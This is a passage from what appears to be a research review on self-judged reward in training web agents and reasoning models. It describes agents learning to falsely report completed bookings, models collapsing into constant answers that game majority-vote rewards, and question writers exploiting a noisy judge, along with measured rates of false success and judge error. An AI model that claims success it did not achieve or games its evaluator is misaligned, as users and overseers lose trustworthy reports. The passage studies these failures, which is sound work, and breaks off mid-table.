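Suppose an agent can sometimes make a restaurant booking. Of its first 100 attempts, 40 succeed, 40 end in admitted failure and 20 are false successes. The judge passes 34 of the successes, 2 of the admitted failures and 9 of the false successes, or 45 in total. After one round of training, the success rate is therefore 34/45, or 76%. Now suppose the agent cannot do a task, perhaps because the site requires a login it lacks. At first it admits failure in 70% of attempts and claims success in 30%.

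| | True success | Acknowledged failure | False success | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task it can do:** start | 40% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| After one round | 76% | 4% | 20% | 73% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 0.3% | 12% | 80% |
| **Task it cannot do:** start | 0% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| After one round | 0% | 21% | 79% | 37% |
| After two rounds | 0% | 3% | 97% | 44% |

On the task the agent can do, training more than doubles true success and reduces false success, because the judge passes a real booking almost twice as often as a false one. But the share of its failures on this task that the agent acknowledges falls from two thirds to about one in forty after two rounds.

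Training can change only how the agent fails on the task it cannot do. The share of runs that end in a false claim of success rises from 30% to 97%, and the apparent success rate rises from 17% to 44%, although the agent never makes a booking. This happens because the judge passes false claims of success more often than admitted failures. If it passed 17% of all failures however they ended, the agent would still admit failure 70% of the time. Group-relative training also favours false claims, because on an impossible task only false positives score above the group's average.

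An average over both tasks hides much of this. If the attempts are split equally between the tasks, true success rises from 20% to 44% in two rounds, and apparent success rises from 31% to 62%. The agent has improved a great deal, but it has also drifted, because the apparent rate has risen by 31 points and the true rate by 24. False success has gone from 25% of all runs to 55%.

A very difficult task falls between these cases. If the agent starts with 1% success, 70% acknowledged failure and 29% false success, false success reaches 87% after two rounds. It then declines, and true success overtakes it in the sixth round. Stopping after three rounds, as Fang and colleagues did, would leave false success near its peak.

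The example treats the agent as having separate weights for each task. Real systems pool the passed runs from all tasks and train one model on them, so tasks with more passed runs contribute more examples. In the first round, the possible task contributes 45 and the impossible task 17. Training on one task can also change the agent's behaviour on another. Of the 45 passed runs on the possible task, 43 end with a claim of success, so the agent may learn to make that claim on impossible tasks sooner than the table suggests.

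Skills learned on one site can also help on another. An agent that learns to log in or to notice a "fully booked" message may then be able to complete a task that was impossible at the start. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found a similar benefit in a simulation. They trained a small classifier on its own accepted answers, along with correct labels for the answers that an imperfect judge rejected. The rate of wrong answers reaching users fell from 33% to 30%, although the researchers had thought that recycling accepted mistakes might increase it. Learning from the mistakes the judge caught also helped the classifier avoid some that the judge could not detect. Training without the recycled answers still worked better, lowering the rate to 25%. Real self-training often lacks the correct labels that this simulation supplied.

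### Why a related judge may miss the same errors

The example assumes that the judge passes 45% of false successes. That share may be higher if the judge is related to the agent, because a copy of the agent is likely to misread the same page in the same way. This can happen even if the copy doesn't prefer the agent's writing.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as problem-solvers and judges on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, further training for reasoning made models accept more of their own mistakes.

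A judge from another company may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using several judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was only as useful as about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5% of items, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

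Even a judge unrelated to the agent can miss a larger share of its errors as the agent becomes more capable. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge school mathematics answers by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from the 14-billion model. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini cut the share of accepted errors from 42% to between 5% and 9%. However, the replacements also rejected more correct answers. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong.

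An agent that judges itself may not avoid this gap, even if the judge improves along with the agent, because Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more lenient towards their own errors. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) also notes that how reliably a model checks its own work is tied to how well it does the task, so a weak agent may also be a weak judge.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed repeated training on data filtered by a judge. In their main model, a program estimates the line that best fits some data, generates new data from that estimate, discards the points the judge rejects, and repeats. The judge compares each point with its own belief about where the line should be. The first rounds can bring the estimate closer to the truth by removing noise. But in the long run the estimate converges to the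 judge's belief, and if that belief is biased, the early gains can stop or reverse. Making the judge stricter without changing its belief affects the speed of convergence but not the final estimate. Experiments with small image and language models gave similar results. This suggests that more rounds of training will not correct a self-judging web agent's false belief about what a completed booking looks like.

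None of these studies tested judges on web runs. They support the idea that related judges share blind spots, but they don't estimate how many false bookings such a judge would accept.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised rewards

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. An agent's apparent success rate can be reasonably accurate before training and become misleading after training has pushed it up.

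Researchers have studied a version of this in reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then score another model's outputs during training. If training continues long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in 2023 how the gap between score and quality grows with more optimisation.

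According to the later research reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the type of error matters more than its frequency. Many developers had moved from learned reward models to automatic checks of answers and code, partly because these seemed hard to exploit. But such checks also have loopholes, which models sometimes learn to use. The review also describes false positives that models did not learn to exploit. In one study, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on separate problems barely changed. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

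Whether a model exploits a loophole depends partly on what else earns a reward. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a trigger word that worked only half the time did not take over, because correct answers earned the reward more reliably. A web agent has no correct runs on a task it cannot do, so false completions can take over even if the judge accepts only 45% of them.

Over-optimisation also need not make true performance fall. Rajput and colleagues analysed a loop in which a judge finds errors and the model trains on corrections to them. Training removes the errors that the judge detects and mostly leaves the others. If the model is wrong with probability $q_0$ at the start and the judge accepts a share $\beta_0$ of its errors, the error rate that reaches users should level off at or below about $q_0\beta_0$. In their simulation, the judge's estimate of this rate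 was about 5%, while the true rate was 25%. They could not test the prediction on real language models because their training made those models worse.

The evidence comes mostly from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Experiments on agents are much rarer than those on mathematics and code. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* examined how errors in judging agents affect training, although Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has yet studied this. *OpenWebRL* also compared judges during training.

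### When checking is easier than doing

However, judging a task can be easier than doing it. An agent may need twenty correct steps to make a booking, while a judge may need only to read the result. A judge can therefore be reliable on tasks that the agent often fails, even if both are the same model. The agents trained by Zhou and colleagues are evidence for this, since they improved even under a judge that was worse at the tasks than they were.

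Lu and colleagues measured how much a judge helps by its "verifier gain", the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the worked example, this equals the improvement in true success from one round of training. On the task the agent can do, 76% of passed runs are real successes, compared with 40% of all runs, so the gain is 36 percentage points. On the impossible task, the gain is zero however good the judge is.

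In tests by Lu and colleagues, judges helped considerably with Sudoku, where finding the solution takes a long search but anyone can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. They also helped considerably with mathematics problems, but much less with factual questions, because a judge that lacks the relevant fact cannot identify the right answer. When models judged their own answers, the gain was small on every kind of task and negligible for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little.

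Self-assigned rewards can still work well in mathematics. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models when their reasoning steps consistently pointed to their final answer. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with this reward and 51.8% when trained with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that simpler self-rewards are easy to exploit. If a model rewards itself for giving its most common answer, it can earn a perfect score by answering "0" to every problem.

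A booking resembles both the Sudoku and the factual question. Checking the restaurant, date, time and party size is like checking a completed grid, because the judge can compare each detail on the screen with the request. But whether the reservation exists is a fact about the company's database. If the agent opened its list of reservations after booking, the judge has good evidence of whether the reservation exists. If the run ends on an ambiguous page, even a very capable judge can only recognise that the evidence is missing.

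The advantage also has to last through training. A judge may easily reject an untrained agent's failures because many end in an error message or an admission that the task wasn't done. Training removes those failures first and leaves the ones that are hardest for the judge to tell from success, so checking can become harder as the agent's score improves.

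## What happened in experiments that trained models on self-assigned reward?

The clearest experiments use mathematics and science questions, not web tasks. Researchers know the correct answers to these questions, so they can withhold them from training and still measure accuracy alongside the self-assigned score. At first the two often rise together. With longer training, the score tends to keep rising while accuracy falls, in some cases until the model gives the same answer to every question. Fewer experiments train agents, and those usually combine the self-assigned score with another source of feedback.

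### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training program gave a reward of 1 to every solution with the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. If 14 solutions gave the answer 7 and 10 gave 12, the solutions that gave 7 received the reward, even if the correct answer was 12. The method can work because, before training, the model's most common answer was right more often than a single attempt.

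Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of competition problems and tested it on other problems. Peak accuracy was about double that of the untrained model with each set. With two of the sets, which have 12,000 and 919 problems, peak accuracy roughly matched that of training with the correct answers. The third set, DAPO, is harder and has 17,398 problems. Accuracy during training on DAPO at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

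The self-assigned reward jumped at almost the same moment. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". This earned the full reward because all 32 solutions agreed. Training on the set of 12,000 problems also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

In April 2026, Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported a similar collapse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote over 16 answers. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846 it was answering 0 to every question. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer, and received the full reward.

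In that example, the model could still do the calculation, but its final answer no longer depended on it. None of these experiments tested whether the same could happen to a web agent, but its closing message could similarly stop depending on what happened during the run. The agent might correctly note that the restaurant is full and still report a booking, if reporting bookings earns the reward.

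### Rewarding confidence

Models can also score themselves in ways other than a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) compared five internal rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
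| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among possible next tokens | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learns to write shorter responses. The entropy rewards average over tokens instead. A model is nearly certain of the next token when it repeats a phrase, so repetition improves the average.

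Tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training with majority voting still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

They also derived how agreement feeds on itself. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's solutions give the majority answer. If training carried one update all the way to its optimum, the new share would be

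$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 40% grows to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula does not include whether the majority answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer remained right or wrong as before, and the model only became more confident in it. Training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

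### When wrong votes still give useful updates

If training on majority votes only strengthened the answer the model already preferred on each problem, it could not correct a wrong majority, and it would be unclear why accuracy improves at all. Yet when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, the model got better at other problems.

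Wilson, Huang and Huang offered an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026). Every problem in a batch changes the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on many other problems push the weights in the same direction.

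If $B$ problems each contribute an error of typical size $s$, the size of their sum is given by

$$\left\lVert \sum_i v_i \right\rVert^2 = B s^2\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr),$$

where $v_i$ is one problem's contribution and $\rho$ measures how closely the contributions align on average. If $\rho$ is zero, the errors partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of $B$. If $\rho$ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Contributions from correct rewards do align, so in a large batch they outgrow errors that don't.

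Wilson and colleagues assigned wrong rewards, in different patterns, to answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated how closely the update from each pattern matched the direction of the update from correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Rewards used | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
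| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed by a rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more reversed by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |

(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.) The rule, which reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, nearly destroyed the direction, while the same share of random errors left it intact. When the majority was wrong, the mistakes still differed from problem to problem. In the first training batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, and the update still favoured correct answers on 82% of them.

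If the result carries over to web agents, training on a wider range of tasks would not average out the errors of a judge that gives higher scores to confident closing messages. Like the rule about length, such a judge makes the same kind of mistake on restaurants, flights and shopping baskets.

The study also found limits to majority voting. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once using majority votes and once using the correct answers. After 20 updates, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the MATH-500 test had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct answers. But the accuracy of its most common answer among 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% after training with correct answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have given most often over many attempts.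 Other models collapsed only after several hundred updates, far more than the 20 in this experiment, but over the nine updates that Wilson and colleagues compared, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

### Why more training problems can cause a collapse

Self-training with majority voting was less stable on larger sets of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subsets of DAPO that ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each time. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed on 512 or more.

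Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason, based on a run that used only the 30 problems from one competition. The model's solutions to each of the 30 problems soon agreed. Once every solution to a problem earns the same reward, that problem provides no further training signal, so learning stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions disagree, so training continues to reward agreement. Eventually, the easiest way for the model to make its solutions agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

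Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turned this idea into a mathematical model in October 2026. Each problem has two possible answers. Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter shifts the answers to all of them the same way. With $N$ problems, each separate parameter gets $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared parameter collects signal from every problem. More problems slow down the learning of individual answers without slowing the shared shift, which has more time to take over. The model predicts a collapse above a critical number of problems,

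$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, $\delta$ is the size of the small random imbalance that starts the shift, and $G$ is larger when the model's initial confidence in its answers is lower.

In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and moderately unsure starting answers, the critical number was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, all the answers became the same and accuracy fell to chance. Halving $\lambda$ made the critical number four to five times as large. When all the starting answers were confident enough, no collapse occurred at any size.

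Ding then trained small neural networks to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding built one network so that any shift common to all inputs cancelled out, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, the collapses returned, which is good evidence that a shared direction causes them. The theory was less useful for forecasting. Predictions based on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

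To stop the network from giving one answer to everything, Ding added a bonus for balancing the two answers across each batch. The network's answers became more varied, but its accuracy still fell to chance because they now followed another pattern unrelated to the task. A model can therefore collapse even when its output is varied and looks plausible.

A web agent's habit of announcing success could be the kind of shared shift that Ding describes, since it applies to every task on every site. This is an analogy, because the theory covers majority votes on questions with a fixed set of answers, and none of these studies measured shared shifts in an agent.

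### When the model checks its answer instead of voting

Web agents rarely train on votes, because two attempts at a booking can both be right even if every click differs. Most self-scoring agents instead use a model to judge each attempt. He and colleagues tested a simple version of this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 42 from 3, 5 and 9 with (9 + 5) × 3. Checking an expression takes a single calculation, so it is easier than searching for one.

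Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, was then prompted again to say whether it was correct, and received its own verdict as the reward. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate because the model found wrong solutions that it approved. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout training. The same models did much worse when trained on trajectory-level entropy instead.

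The self-check depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. The version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions learned with both wordings, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

This is the most encouraging of the reasoning experiments for self-judging agents. But a Countdown solution, like a completed Sudoku grid, contains everything needed to check it, while the last page of a booking run often lacks some of the information needed to check the booking.

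### Agents that learned from a model's verdicts

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, studied an agent that answers factual questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. The agent acts over several steps but does not operate websites. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, invents the questions, answers them, and judges the answers. Training improves these three roles in turn. The answering role earns reward when the judge accepts its answers. The question-writing role earns reward when the judge accepts some attempts at a question and rejects others, since mixed verdicts should indicate useful difficulty.

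In October 2025, Sun and colleagues reported an experiment in which they did not train the judge. For two cycles the questions became harder and the answers improved. In the third, the question writer began to produce questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The judge could not assess them, and its verdicts became nearly random. Because the question writer was rewarded for mixed verdicts, it could exploit this randomness to earn high rewards while the answering role stopped improving.

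Web training systems could have the same weakness, because *WebRL* and *OpenWebRL* also favour tasks that the agent seems to complete only sometimes. If an unreliable judge occasionally marks an impossible booking as complete, the booking looks like one of these tasks, so the system keeps training on it.

When Sun and colleagues trained the judge on attempts at the new questions, the exploitation shrank considerably and the agent improved for longer, though its progress still levelled off after several cycles. In the third cycle, they added a small set of examples with known correct and incorrect answers, drawn from 1% of an existing training set. The agent's test accuracy rose further, which suggests that the judge's ability had been limiting the agent's progress.

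A preliminary experiment compared judges for the same agent. A frozen copy of the starting model gave better results than a program that looked for the exact reference answer in the text. A judge that shared the agent's weights, and so changed during training, did better still. This seems to contradict the concern about related judges, but the judge could also use the search tool, so it could find more evidence about an answer as it got better at searching. Most judges of web runs only read what the agent recorded.

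Xue, Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) gave self-judgment a smaller role in *StraTA*. They trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. The agent writes a short plan and then acts on it. When the run ends, the environment scores the outcome. The agent also reviews its own steps, and the program penalises those that neither followed the plan nor made progress.

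The agent with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 84.2% of WebShop tasks, and one with 1.5 billion reached 90.7% and 82.5%. These results come from the whole method, including the plans, so they can't be credited to the self-review alone. The agent's scores for its own steps can only lower the reward. If it scores a wasted step too generously, the step may go uncorrected, but the score can't make a failed purchase count as a success.

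Neither experiment trained a web agent only on its own verdicts and checked those verdicts against the site's records in each round. The 2024 study of Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat on WebArena came closer, since more runs passed its filter in the second round while true success fell by four tasks out of 812. That looks like drift, but a fall this small could easily be chance. These experiments therefore don't measure the size of the drift in a web agent's purchases or bookings.

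### What separates the stable cases from the collapses

Self-assigned reward is safer when the agent cannot change the labels it is scored against. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every DAPO problem and then used those answers as fixed labels. Many of the labels were wrong, but training stayed stable and accuracy matched the best result from continually updated votes. With fixed labels, a model that answers "1" to everything earns little reward. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the problems had a fixed wrong label, chosen from the model's own most frequent mistakes.

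Fixed labels gave protection in mathematics because each stored label is one answer to a known problem, and nothing the model writes can change it. The frozen judge in the search experiment was a problem because it had to assess whatever new questions or behaviour training produced, including material unlike anything it could assess reliably at the start. A frozen judge of web runs has to do the same, so freezing it does not give the protection that fixed labels do.

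The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. They then trained the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions that included the reasoning, after which majority voting improved it. Majority voting did not improve the model when the fine-tuning used the same problems without the reasoning. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer before self-training begins.

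He et al. saw a similar contrast between related models. The share of self-assigned rewards that matched the correct ones fell almost to zero by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

Problem difficulty has a comparable effect. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, it did not collapse in three passes and performed about as well as a model trained with correct answers on the full set. They could identify the easy problems without knowing the answers by choosing those on which the untrained model's answers agreed with each other most often. Agreement on these problems was already about 90% early in training, so the model could gain little more reward by exploiting it. They did not rule out a collapse with longer training.

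Developers often want a web agent to learn tasks it cannot yet do, and the incentive for false completions is strongest on those tasks. The self-judging agent in *WebEvolver* levelled off rather than collapsing, but its training lasted only three rounds. In the majority-vote experiments, training looked just as healthy for a few hundred updates before accuracy fell.

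## How often do agents and their judges call a failed task complete?

How far a self-training loop drifts depends partly on how many failed runs its judge marks as successful. In tests from 2025 and 2026, judges of web agents marked 1% to 60% of failed runs as successful, depending on the judge, the model behind it and the labels used as ground truth. Agents that use tools and apps claimed success in 3% to 76% of the runs they failed.

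### AgentRewardBench and WebJudge

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree, reached 69.8%. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

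Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, identified one reason why judges are too generous. The judge supplied with WebVoyager reads the screenshots and the agent's closing message, but not the list of actions. The closing messages often contained false statements, which led the judge to pass failed runs. With GPT-4o, this judge agreed with people on only 73.9% of runs. Another judge looked only at the final screenshot and missed what had happened earlier. Both judges agreed with people less often on longer runs.

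Xue and colleagues built WebJudge as a replacement. It first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating of a restaurant. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score 3 or more. Finally, it uses the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded, without reading the closing message.

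People judged whether six agents had completed 300 tasks across 136 live websites. The strongest of the six were OpenAI's Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7. WebJudge, an automatic judge running on o4-mini, agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs. The success rates it gave the agents differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

That small average gap hides many errors that cancel out. WebJudge with o4-mini gave Operator a success rate of 58.3%, close to the 61.3% that people gave it, but its verdicts differed from theirs on 16.3% of runs. These figures imply that it passed about 17% of the failed runs and rejected about 16% of the successful ones. With GPT-4o, it passed about 37% of Operator's failed runs and rejected only 6% of the successful ones. WebJudge overstated the success rates of all six agents with GPT-4o and understated all six with o4-mini.

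On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision, well above the earlier limit of 70%, but it did so by rejecting many successful runs. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, compared with the experts' 55.1%.

### How the Universal Verifier works

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, a judge that makes many separate model calls for each run. One example task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier judges such a run in six steps.

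1. Write a rubric. A model turns the request into separate criteria without seeing the run. Here they include identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon and moving through the purchase.
2. Match the screenshots. A model scores every screenshot against every criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant few for each one. A page from the magazine counts towards the first criterion and the Amazon checkout towards the last.
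3. Score the rubric twice. The first score uses only the agent's text and actions, and the second adds the screenshots. A difference between the two may reveal something the agent made up. If its account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. Look for side effects. A separate check searches for lasting changes that the user did not ask for. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart.
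5. Judge the outcome. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
6. Diagnose failures. A model records what went wrong and at which step.

For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this took 65 model calls.

An early version of the verifier wrote and scored the rubric in one call, and it tended to write lenient criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Separating the first and third steps fixed this. Other rubrics were too harsh because they included requirements that the user had never stated. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

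The verifier reports the rubric score as its process score, separately from the outcome. For purchases, an agent passes on both process and outcome if it stops at the final payment step because the user has not authorised the payment. A shopping run can therefore count as a success even though the agent placed no order.

### How many failed runs does the Universal Verifier pass?

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with the two older judges on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs with human labels for both process and outcome. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives the judges' error rates on outcome.

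| Judge and its model | Microsoft labels: false positive rate | Microsoft labels: false negative rate | Browserbase labels: false positive rate | Browserbase labels: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
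| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failed runs than the others, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. Rejecting a successful run usually harms training less than passing a failed one.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the verifier's design. When they ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, those judges passed fewer failed tasks but rejected more successful ones. Their overall agreement with people improved only modestly, and WebJudge's got worse on the Microsoft labels. The model also matters a great deal. On the Microsoft labels, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of failed tasks when it ran on GPT-4o and 15% on o4-mini. A developer who copied the design but used a cheaper model could lose most of the benefit.

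The true error rates may also be higher than they look. The developers refined the verifier over 32 experiments using the 140 Microsoft runs, so the 1% is partly a result of tuning. The Browserbase annotators read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons before giving the labels used in the table. This favours the Universal Verifier over the other two judges, whose reasons the annotators did not see.

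The annotators had already judged the same runs before seeing the verifier's verdict. Measured against those earlier labels, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 5% but a false negative rate of 62%. The published rates imply that the annotators first counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes, and only about 18 after reading the verifier's reasons, so the 31% in the table represents only five or six runs.

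Because Fara-7B rarely succeeded on the Browserbase runs, even the Universal Verifier passed 7 failed runs along with roughly 12 successful ones. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o passed about 16 successful runs and 53 failed ones, so an agent trained on the runs it passed would have learned mostly from failures.

### What a stricter judge does to published success rates

Rosset and colleagues then used the Universal Verifier to score runs by Fara-7B and by an agent built on GPT-5, and compared the results with those of each benchmark's own judge.

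| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate by the benchmark's judge | Success rate by the Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager fell by half although its runs had not changed. The lower figure is also a model's verdict and not a check of the websites' records. If the Universal Verifier rejects three in ten successes here as well, the true rate is probably higher than 37.9%. (The correction for a judge's errors requires error rates measured on similar runs.)

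The WebVoyager judge also understates the difference between the agents. GPT-5 leads Fara-7B by 16 points when the WebVoyager judge scores them and by 33 points when the Universal Verifier does. A high false positive rate narrows the gap because the weaker agent fails more often, so the judge wrongly passes more of its attempts.

Microsoft has since used the Universal Verifier to choose training data. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a program that filters an agent's runs on live websites by the verifier's process score and also rejects runs in which the agent should have stopped to ask the user but didn't. For tasks that change stored data, Microsoft prefers synthetic websites, where its judge makes fewer labelling errors.

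A judge can be very accurate in synthetic applications. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested one across 16 applications built for the project, using 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Human annotators found that 475 of the accepted runs were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. The researchers call this figure a false negative rate, but that term means the share of successful runs that the judge rejected. These results don't show how accurate the judge would be on a live shop with unfamiliar pages.

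### How often do agents report success after failing?

In June 2026, Advani counted false successes, where an agent calls a failed task complete, in 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents talk to a simulated customer and call tools, such as a function that cancels a booking, but they don't browse websites. At the end of each run, a program checks whether the database is in the state the task required.

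Advani labelled the 1,730 failed runs by searching their closing messages. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and nothing that admitted failure or handed the customer over to a person. A human annotator read 200 of the labelled runs in full and agreed with the label on 91.5% of them.

| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
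|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
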